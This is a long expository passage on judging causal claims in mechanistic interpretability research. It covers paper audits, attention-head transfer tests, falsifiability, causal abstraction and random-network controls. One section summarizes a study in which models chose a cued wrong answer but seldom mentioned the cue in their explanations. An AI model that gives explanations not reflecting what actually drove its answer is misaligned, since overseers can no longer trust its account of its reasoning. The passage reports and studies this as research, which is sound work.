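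Second, evidence that a component is sufficient for a behavior doesn't show that it is necessary. Suppose two components, A and B, both carry the information that the prompt is about France, and later layers answer "Paris" if they receive it from either one. If a researcher removes both and then restores A, the model answers "Paris" again, so A is sufficient. But if the researcher removes only A, the model still answers "Paris", so A is not necessary. The same is true of B. A paper that reports only the restoration of A could easily lead readers to think that the model depends on it. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both restoration and removal, although even this wouldn't prove that no third component could take over.

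The third gap is between the tested prompts and all other prompts. The 93 successes all came from prompts of the form "The capital of France is". They are little evidence of what happens with a question in Japanese, or in a long conversation where the user mentioned France ten pages earlier. The assessor can close this gap by adding "on prompts of this form" to the claim, which is faster than closing it by experiment.

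If steering a model by adding a direction reliably makes it more polite, the direction can be used to control politeness. The claim that the model has an internal politeness variable needs more evidence, because the direction may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the direction work on other kinds of text without changing unrelated behaviour. Ideally, they would also want a causal abstraction, which is a formal match between interventions on a simple algorithm and interventions on the network.

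### How often papers claim more than they show

To estimate how common such gaps are, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of each claim's method with the level of its wording. They classed probing as association and patching as intervention. For wording, they classed "predicts" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "computes", "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. In 99 of the 185 usable claims, or 53.5%, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method reached. Most were one level too high, but 23 were two levels too high, typically because a paper used a probe and wrote "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so shortage of space doesn't explain the gaps.

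The exact figure deserves little weight. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the original coding under human oversight. When seven language models repeated the coding from fixed instructions, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across models. Under those instructions, "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and "encodes" counted as a counterfactual claim. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers places "X encodes Y" at the level of association. Under a more lenient coding of conventional phrases, the original figure falls to 47.0%.

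Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could misunderstand a claim, not whether the finding was wrong. Several groups had replicated the results of one paper that used overly strong language.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines the identification assumptions that papers leave unstated. These are conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. For example, a 2023 paper used patching to find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that identifies the recipient in sentences like "Mary gave a book to John". Concluding that the model normally uses this circuit requires assuming, among other things, that patching didn't activate a pathway that is usually dormant. The size of the patching effect can't confirm this, because activating a dormant pathway could also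 produce a large effect. Other researchers later showed that a version of this problem does occur.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing. One person coded each paper on four dimensions, recording the passages and reasons behind each decision:

| Dimension | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 8 implicitly causal; 2 explicitly causal with no stated basis; 0 explicitly causal with a basis; 0 purely associational |
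| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 partly; 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its assumptions could fail? | 0 yes; 3 in part; 7 no |
| Does it treat a success measure, such as a patching effect, as if it established the causal claim? | 5 yes; 3 in part; 2 no |

The two papers that kept success measures and assumptions apart were both mainly about how such measures can mislead.

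Ten papers are very few, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately. Even if they had drawn the ten at random and found no dedicated section, the true share of papers with one could be as high as 26%, because

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The sample was deliberately chosen, so it doesn't support even that calculation, and Lin and Liu say they are not estimating how common the problem is. The coding also required judgment, because six papers discussed their assumptions in some form, and a reader who puts less weight on headings might find that adequate.

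In a follow-up audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no sections dedicated to assumptions. Depending on how their disagreements were settled, 19 or 26 papers substituted a success measure for an assumption. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues. Abstracts seldom mention a section on assumptions, so finding no mention of one in 30 abstracts is weak evidence that the sections don't exist. The coders also agreed poorly about disclosure, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

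Lin and Liu propose that a paper's abstract state whether the paper makes a causal claim and on what basis. They want the main text to number the assumptions and explain, for each one, what would count against it and what happens to the conclusion if it fails. They accept that these lists could become boilerplate. If a paper doesn't list its assumptions, an assessor can still identify them by asking what else would have to be true for each causal claim in the claims table to hold.

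These audits suggest that the habits Lipton and Steinhardt described persist in interpretability, mainly as causal verbs that are stronger than the experiments support. Without an earlier count for comparison, they can't show whether things have improved since 2018. There is some evidence about suggestive names. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". Among computer science preprints that mention a system, network or model, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about large language models, it reached 48%. In an older collection of language-processing papers, from 2007 to 2022, interpretability was among the three topics with the highest rates.

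This measures human-like wording, which may be harmless and which Ibrahim and Cheng think often helps researchers find ideas. The measurement is still a reason for an assessor to do the rewriting step on every paper.

### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

An experiment by Quirke (2026) suggests that different kinds of evidence don't always agree, which makes careful wording more important. The experiment concerns attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. Researchers often assign a head a role, such as selecting subtraction, if removing it damages a behaviour, a probe can read the task from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke asked whether heads that pass all three tests also carry a computation that works when moved into another prompt.

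The experiment used three models with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. It included 25 questions for each of five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. Factual questions served as a comparison.

*Necessity.* Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured the drop in the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. A head's score was

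damage to the target task − largest damage to any other task.

For 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including the factual questions, this produced a set of five heads whose removal mainly hurt the target task. In Qwen, removing the five heads for clock times left about 15% of the original probability on that task (damage of 1.875) and about 62% on the worst-affected other task (damage of 0.486).

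The evidence for decodability is that simple probes on the combined output of five heads identified the kind of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. Some of the strongest directions in the heads' activations followed surface features of the prompts.

In the reversal test, Quirke removed heads and then restored their original activations, either only at the words of the prompt or only at the words of the answer. For the leading clock-time head in Qwen, restoring it in the prompt undid 82% of the damage, and restoring it in the answer undid 6%. Its contribution therefore came before the model started to answer, which is when one would expect the model to choose an operation. For Qwen's leading arithmetic head, the figures were 2% and 100%, so that head seems to support giving the answer.

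*Transfer.* Finally, Quirke copied a head's activation from one prompt into another that asked for a different operation, for example from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. If the activation carries "add", copying it should shift the model's output towards the answer that addition would give. In the important control, the activation came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt, so there was no new operation to carry over.

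For the clock-time head, the transfer raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable. The control raised it more, by 1.338, or about 3.8 times, so the transfer result alone would have been misleading. Answers that made no sense for either operation also became more probable. The head seems to have carried a good deal of general context from the old prompt and nothing specific to addition.

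The main results include eight heads or sets of heads that worked mostly in the prompt. None of them passed the transfer test:

| Model and task | What was moved | Damage repaired from the prompt | Effect of transfer on the other operation's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | One head | 0.82 | +1.209, less than the control |
| Llama, digits | One head | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | One head | 0.95 | −0.21 |
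| Llama, comparison | Another head | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | One head | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | One head | 0.95 | Broad; controls moved similarly |
| Mistral, comparison | Five heads | 0.83 | Broad; controls moved similarly |

(Values above 1 mean that the restoration slightly overshot.)

A failed transfer could also mean that the method is too weak to detect a success, so Quirke tried it on cases where a movable state was known to exist. One was a function vector, a direction that earlier research had shown could carry a task into a new prompt. Adding it to Qwen's activations raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. This seriously limits the check, because the head experiments also had to override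 an explicit request.

A second check used a tiny network trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the network developed a compact state for the operation. Changing that state made the network give the other operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs didn't develop a strong state of this kind, so they couldn't test the method. The successful run also involved a direction in the residual stream rather than the output of an attention head.

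Quirke extended the test to two-step sums in Qwen, such as (a + b) × c. A probe could easily tell whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 11%. One way, the intervention hardly affected the model, so that zero is less informative. An attempt to repeat the test in Llama failed its preliminary checks, so it provides no evidence for or against the claim.

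The study has other gaps. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the results for attention heads lack proper error margins. Quirke tested attention heads, so an operation might still be stored in MLPs or spread across many components. For these reasons, he doesn't conclude that the models lack a movable state for the operation.

The narrower conclusion, that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee passing the fourth, is better supported. The clock-time result is the most convincing evidence for it, because the intervention clearly had an effect there and the control had a slightly larger one. Two weaker claims about that head still hold: it matters for clock-time questions, and restoring it in the prompt repairs most of the damage. An assessor would keep the table rows for those claims and write "not supported" beside the claim that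 the head selects addition.

The atlas team's patching result has a similar weakness. They copied part of an activation from a prompt about Italy's capital and got "Rome", but that part may have carried the answer "Rome" rather than the country Italy. To test this, they could copy the same part from "The currency of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". An answer of "Tokyo" would suggest that the part carries the country, while "yen" would suggest that it carries the answer. If the model still answers "Paris", they would need to check that the method can detect such a transfer before drawing a conclusion.

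## Asking what would count against the framework

For each row of the claims table, an assessor should ask what observation would count against the claim, and whether anyone could make that observation. Before running the experiment with Japan, the atlas team can say which answer would count against their claim. For many claims about neural networks, no one has specified such a result.

### Popper's criterion and claims of existence

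Popper separated scientific claims from other kinds by asking what would count against them. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some observation that someone could make, and the more it rules out, the more it tells us about the world. "Patching the country changes the capital that this model gives" is falsifiable because the model might still answer "Paris" after the patch. "The model has a rich understanding of geography" can't be falsified until someone specifies which mistakes such a model would never make.

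Popper's criterion rests on the logical point that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans proves it. A single unicorn would verify an existence claim such as "unicorns exist", but no search could refute it, because a unicorn might always be somewhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper rejected verifiability as the mark of science partly because "unicorns exist" would then count as scientific.

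Interpretability papers contain many claims of this form, such as "language models have components that store countries". Researchers can make them testable by limiting the search. Suppose the atlas team's model has 30 layers with 30 attention heads each. They could claim that removing some single head lowers accuracy on 500 listed questions about capitals by at least 20 percentage points. The model has only 900 heads, so a researcher can remove each in turn. If no removal lowers accuracy by at least 20 points, the claim is false.

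The claim that some set of ten heads has this effect is also bounded, but there are about 9 × 10²² such sets, too many to try. The team would therefore also have to name a search procedure, such as building the set one head at a time by adding whichever head does the most damage. A failed search would refute the claim that this procedure finds such a set in this model. An atlas might still exist in another form, so the team should claim only the bounded version.

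### Blaming something other than the framework

A black swan is easy to recognise, but predictions about networks usually depend on more than the framework. Suppose the team copies the country part of an activation from a prompt about Japan into "The currency of France is" and expects "yen". They are also assuming that the model knows Japan's currency, that they have located the country correctly, and that the patch is strong enough to override the word "France" earlier in the prompt. If F is the framework, A stands for these auxiliary assumptions and O is the expected observation, the reasoning after a failure is:

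if F and A, then O; not O; therefore not (F and A).

If the model still answers "euro" after the patch, at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic doesn't determine which. The atlas's defenders can therefore keep the atlas and blame the patch.

This is the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls it holist underdetermination, meaning that we can't test hypotheses in isolation, so a failed prediction leaves open how we should respond. Even describing a result can require auxiliary assumptions. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* mention an experiment on the nature of light in which, strictly speaking, a greenish spot appeared to the right of a whitish one. Without background assumptions, we can't conclude anything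 from that about the speed of light in water or air, let alone whether light consists of waves or particles.

Sometimes the auxiliary assumption is at fault. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Le Verrier blamed the assumption that no other planet was pulling on it. Their explanation was a good one because anyone with a telescope could check it. They calculated where the unseen planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune.

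An assessor can also ask the atlas team to list its auxiliary assumptions before running the currency experiment and to check as many as it can. The team can ask the model for Japan's currency without any patch, and confirm that the same patch changes "Paris" to "Tokyo" in a prompt about capitals. If both checks succeed and the model still answers "euro" in the patched currency experiment, the claim of a shared store becomes much harder to defend.

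### An early demand for falsifiable interpretability

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too little on hypotheses that could be shown to be wrong. One of their two case studies is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Other researchers had found that many of these maps hardly changed when they reset the network's parameters to random values, so people can't have learned much about the network from those maps.

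The other case study is a neuron that researchers found in a language model in 2017, which tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When others later removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so finding the neuron had taught researchers little about how the network worked.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis by rewriting one about feature-selective neurons, meaning neurons that respond mainly to one feature:

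| Their label | Hypothesis, shortened | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing definite, because "foundation" is vague |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons | Finding none |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower it | Unchanged accuracy |
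| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on directions spread across neurons, removing those should hurt more | Damage unrelated to selectivity, or greater damage from removing the directions |

The weak version is falsifiable but too easy to satisfy. If each of 10,000 neurons has a 1% chance of passing a selectivity test by luck, about 100 will pass. Leavitt and Morcos therefore ask for a baseline and for some link between the neurons and what the network does.

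The strong version improves on the others mainly by naming a rival and giving it a different prediction. Leavitt and Morcos also say that it separates necessity from sufficiency, which seems wrong, because both of its experiments remove something and so can only test necessity. They are more careful elsewhere about what removal can show. Some neurons respond selectively to one class of image, and removing them from a finished network can't reveal whether the network needed to develop them. Nobody could test that until Leavitt and Morcos built a training penalty on such neurons. Networks trained with the penalty largely did without them.

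### How a framework becomes untestable

A framework can start out testable and stop being so, often without anyone intending it. This happens in four main ways.

Sometimes the measurement presupposes the conclusion. A team that wants to know whether a model represents only a few concepts at a time might train an SAE and count how many dictionary items it uses for each activation. The count will be low, but it probably would have been low whatever the model was doing, because the training penalised the SAE for using items. The reconstruction error at that count would be better evidence, since the penalty does nothing to keep the error small.

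Researchers can also broaden key terms after seeing the results. Suppose they label an item in a dictionary "France" and then find it active on a recipe for croissants, so they change the label to "French culture". When the item also activates on an article about Quebec, they change the label to "the French-speaking world". After a few more changes, no text could count against the label. Changing a label is reasonable if researchers then test whether the new one predicts which of 100 new texts will activate the item.

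Researchers may set the limits of a claim after seeing the results. If patching the country works on four of ten kinds of prompt, the team might claim that the atlas applies to "direct factual questions" and define these as the four kinds that worked. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to web text. Someone could similarly reply that the feature was only meant for chats. That may be true, but they would have to test it on new text.

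The fourth problem is a mapping from concept to network so flexible that anything fits. It is the hardest to notice because it can remain even when researchers define every term and boundary in advance.

### Causal abstraction with an unrestricted map

The best-studied example is causal abstraction, the formal match between a simple algorithm and a network. For instance, a model should continue the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such prompts uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

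To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher takes a second prompt in which the first person is the giver. In the algorithm, the researcher replaces the variable's value with the value from the second prompt, so the output for the mango prompt becomes "Kristi". The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network. This requires an alignment map φ, which re-describes an activation in new coordinates, rather as one can describe a position on a map by distance and bearing instead of by east and north. If h is the activation for the mango prompt, h′ is the activation for the second prompt, and the first k of d new coordinates stand for the variable, then

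z = φ(h), z′ = φ(h′),

h_new = φ⁻¹(z′₁, …, z′ₖ, zₖ₊₁, …, z_d).

The network continues from h_new. If it outputs "Kristi", its output matches the algorithm's on this exchange. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges on which the two outputs match. Researchers usually train φ to maximize this share on some prompts and measure it on others.

Most researchers use a linear φ, such as a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible map. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network, provided that:

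- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Because of the last condition, the theorem covers only rival algorithms for the same task. It does not show that a network that does addition can be matched to an algorithm for multiplication. But researchers hope to find out which algorithm a network uses for a task, and under these conditions they cannot learn this from a perfect match.

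This is roughly because φ can work like an enormous lookup table. Every input produces a distinct activation, so φ can identify both prompts exactly. Every output can be reached from some activation, so φ⁻¹ can supply an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm would have given. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third conditions fail in some settings, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

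Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that researchers can often match an algorithm to a network if the map between them is flexible enough. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, a flexible map matched two candidate algorithms almost perfectly in every layer. Linear maps matched them much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which on its own would look like evidence of where the network stores its variables. A flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on a version of the network with random weights. Another algorithm, which copies the first input before computing the answer, stayed at about 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map was too small to match it.

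Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using prompts like the one about the mango. Only the larger models learn this task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before any training, when their parameters were random. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they can't do the task, so in practice the problem extends beyond what the theorem proves.

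Requiring the map to be linear makes it possible again for the test to fail. For the largest model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Flexible maps with enough layers scored almost perfectly throughout training. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

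Researchers who restrict the map to linear functions have to assume that the network stores the relevant information linearly, so they can't use the same analysis as evidence that it does. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but admit they can't justify this formally. They recommend deciding case by case. An assessor can at least ask whether the researchers chose the family of maps before seeing the scores, and whether the map works on cases unlike those used to train it. A flexible map that Sutter and colleagues tested failed on prompts with new names.

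### Three proposals from 2026

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to serve as a way of evaluating models, and argue that its claims must first be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They scored four families of methods:

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
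| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

(A concept bottleneck model has to predict concepts chosen by experts and base its output on those.)

No family of methods meets all three standards. The scores summarize opinion, because Lee and colleagues give no procedure for assigning them. It is also odd to score methods for falsifiability, because claims about the same method can differ in whether they are falsifiable. For example, "this probe will identify the country in 90 of 100 new prompts" is falsifiable, but "this probe reveals the model's sense of place" isn't.

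Their invented example of a translation model is more useful. In its training data, all the doctors are men and there are no other men. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men, however many times they repeat the analysis on similar sentences. The two interpretations differ only in their predictions for new cases, so the neuron's response to a sentence about a female doctor would count against one of them.

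McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to make a whole description of a network falsifiable by setting four numerical bars before the analysis. The network is a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that reads strings of brackets and reports, among other things, how deeply they are nested. McCann applied the bars to the original model, and then used its description to predict four more models trained from different random starting points:

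| What the bar compares | Threshold | Original model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, missed | Three passed, one missed |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0, guaranteed | 0.264 to 0.298, all failed |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, guaranteed | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
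| Predicted and measured effects of removal (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, guaranteed | Same measurement as patching |

The original model could not fail three of the bars. McCann's description of the model was the trained model itself with labels on its parts, so the weights had to match. The two correlations used integrated gradients as the predictor, which is mathematically equal to the effect it was supposed to predict, apart from rounding. McCann acknowledges this and treats only the first bar as a real test of the original model. That bar can catch errors. When McCann built a decoy with blurred outputs for nesting depth, its KL divergence was nearly 1,000 times higher.

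Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes an evidence standard for claims about self-explanation, which concern whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer or is a plausible story made up afterwards. To give the answers a known cause, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

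The standard requires a control for each kind of internal evidence. The control should follow the same procedure as closely as possible but carry no information about which option the cue named. For example, copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted the model's next-word predictions by 0.194, which could be mistaken for evidence that the explanation uses the cue. But activations from a run where the cue named a different option shifted the predictions by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from copying in activations of any kind.

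The main test used directions from which the option named by the cue can be recovered. The upper end of the 95% interval for |θ₀|/|θ| must be below 0.50, where θ is the effect of intervening on such a direction and θ₀ is the effect of the control. The interval for θ must also exclude zero, and θ₀ must be close to zero.

Of the three main models, Llama-3.2-3B came closest to passing. The recovered directions accounted for about 95% of the variation linked to the cue, and removing them had a clear but tiny effect, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. This effect was larger than that of random directions with similar geometry, but directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it, so the result failed. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one of two interventions, but that intervention changed the activations roughly three times as much as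 one control and twelve times as much as the other. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass together with this problem and did not change the rule.

Failing this standard means only that the claim is "not established", because the cue might influence the explanation by a route the experiment didn't examine. This is fair, but it leaves "the explanation uses the cue somehow" as an unbounded existence claim. Despite the paper's title, the experiments can falsify only the inference from a particular result to that claim.

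### Fixing tests while the concepts still change

McCann's first bar shows the benefit of preregistering a study, which means fixing its hypothesis and threshold before seeing the data. A divergence of 0.000174 would look excellent in a paper with no stated threshold, but here it fails. The threshold is still partly arbitrary, and a model that scored 0.000099 would hardly be better understood, so an assessor should consider the size of the divergence as well as whether it passed.

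A plan set in advance also doesn't enforce itself. McCann describes one change, in how training kept the weights small, as the project's only deviation from its plan. The paper records at least three others:

- The plan was to predict the effects of patching with attribution patching, an approximation based on gradients. In five models, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59, so McCann switched to integrated gradients.
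- A description taken from the trained model replaced one written by hand.
- The sample for the first bar shrank from 10⁸ cases to 10⁷.

McCann gives reasons for all of these changes, and attribution patching does seem to have been a bad predictor. But the first two replaced tests that could fail on the original model with tests that couldn't. A reader who saw only "pre-registered" and the passing scores would be badly misled.

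A bigger difficulty for exploratory work is that a plan can commit researchers to the wrong concept. Eftekharizadeh first looked for a single direction that would capture the cue. This could not work, because the cue can name any of up to seven options, and the differences between them don't lie along one line. Sticking to a plan built on that concept would have been pointless.

Eftekharizadeh dealt with this by dividing the questions into three parts. The development part was for building and revising the method, which included replacing the single direction with one for each pair of options. The selection part was for settling remaining choices, such as the layer. Eftekharizadeh then froze everything and analysed the test part once. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the cue's direction had an apparent effect of 0.0018 on the selection part, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test part,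 the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

Both papers are single-author preprints, so they illustrate the practice but don't show how well it works in general. Still, the atlas team could divide its data the same way. They can redefine "atlas" as often as they like while working on half of their countries, as long as they log each definition they try. Before they look at the other half, they should register the auxiliary checks and the narrowest claim whose terms have stopped changing. They don't have to register the whole framework, and probably couldn't.

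### How much a passed test is worth

Even a fair test may provide little support for a framework. *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* distinguishes the claim that evidence can't prove a theory from the claim that it can't even make one probable, and the first doesn't imply the second. The more strongly a framework's rivals predicted a result, the less that result raises the framework's probability.

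Suppose an assessor gives the shared store a prior probability of 0.20, and the shared store gives some result R a probability of 0.95. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the framework F after observing R is

P(F | R) = P(R | F) P(F) / [P(R | F) P(F) + P(R | not F) P(not F)].

Let R be the finding that one probe can read the country from prompts about capitals and from prompts about currencies. Models with separate mechanisms would probably show this too, because the word "France" appears in both kinds of prompt. If the rivals give R a probability of 0.80, the posterior is

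0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 0.23.

The team has a successful experiment and the assessor has barely moved. Now let R be the finding that disabling the components found with questions about capitals also ruins answers about currencies and languages, but leaves arithmetic alone. If the rivals give this a probability of only 0.05, the posterior is

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83.

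The framework predicted both results equally strongly, so the entire difference comes from the rivals' predictions. Those predictions are also the weakest part of the calculation, because 0.05 has to cover every rival, including those nobody has thought of.

Doubtful auxiliary assumptions reduce what either outcome can show. In the second experiment, suppose there is a 40% chance that the team disabled the wrong components, in which case R is no likelier under the framework than under its rivals. The framework then gives R a probability of

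0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59.

| Probability of the shared store | Auxiliaries secure | Auxiliaries doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| If R occurs | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| If R doesn't occur | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Doubts about the method thus protect the framework from a failed prediction, which is a numerical example of the Duhem–Quine problem, but they also make a successful prediction weaker evidence for it. Defenders who would have explained away the absence of R can't claim that the framework gave R a probability of 0.95, because the probabilities it gives to R and to its absence must add up to 1.

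### When an early framework deserves room to change

Defenders of a young framework may reply that it is too early to make these demands. New concepts are rarely right the first time, and if astronomers had dropped every theory at its first failed prediction, they would have dropped Newton's theory of gravity when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit.

This is a good reason to keep working on a framework, though not to believe it. It holds when the reformulated version makes a new prediction that could fail, and when researchers test that prediction on new data and leave the earlier failure on the record. (The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged revisions in a similar way.)

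McCann's response to the failed bars mostly meets these conditions. The original description had predicted the other four models badly, so McCann proposed that the models do the same computation in coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. This proposal is testable rather than just an excuse, because it implies that an SAE trained on one model should work on another after a single rotation. Without the rotation, the SAE typically did worse than always guessing the average activation. With it, the SAE recovered over 96% of the variation in the small models, and 85% to 99% in nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, a larger language model that had played no part in suggesting the idea. McCann also reports that the activity of individual features still matched only partly, and that the weights still missed their bar even after a search for the best rotation.

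The switch to integrated gradients doesn't meet the conditions, since it led to no prediction about the original model that could have failed.

If the currency experiment fails, the atlas's defenders might respond that currencies have a separate page. If they name the components that make up this page, and predict that disabling them will ruin answers about currencies but not about capitals, they have a new claim worth testing. If they can say only that the page must be somewhere in the model, the assessor should record that the shared store failed its test and that nothing testable has replaced it.

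## Checking for artefacts and for rival explanations that fit equally well

A prediction can come true for reasons that have nothing to do with the framework. Sometimes the result is an artefact, meaning the method would have returned it whatever the network was doing. In other cases the result is real, but a rival explanation fits it just as well. It makes sense to check for artefacts first, because if the result is an artefact, there is no finding about the network to explain.

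### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

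*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. In interpretability, that system is usually a network with random weights. Probes recover information from such networks with high accuracy. Saliency maps, causal abstraction, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit searches have also produced plausible explanations of them.

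As a remedy, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of a poll. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they score errors. They would then report their uncertainty and compare the result with explicit alternatives, such as the possibility that a random network would give the same score.

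That alternative leads to a simple test. A researcher computes a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tries this on BERT, an older language model, with 100 random versions for comparison. Probes on every layer of the trained model told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions.

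The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer, and it remains after the embeddings pass through random layers. Comparing a probe's accuracy with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the model's layers computed from what was already in the embeddings.

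*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because exploration is supposed to generate hypotheses, not test them. The exemption seems right for confidence sets and formal definitions, but less convincing for comparisons with a random network, because the paper also points out that several of these need no retraining and very little computing. A team that has spent months looking at features can probably take an afternoon to check whether an untrained network has them too.

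### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
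- the same, but with the trained embeddings and the final conversion into tokens left in place;
- the model as it stood before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable embedding.

They drew 100 dictionary items at random from each SAE. A second language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, read texts that activated an item and wrote a description of it. The model was then given more texts with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the item. An item scores well if its description lets the model tell correct marks from incorrect ones.

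In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models. An earlier study of single-layer transformers had also found that such scores separated trained networks from random ones, so the overlap seems to grow with model size, at least in this family.

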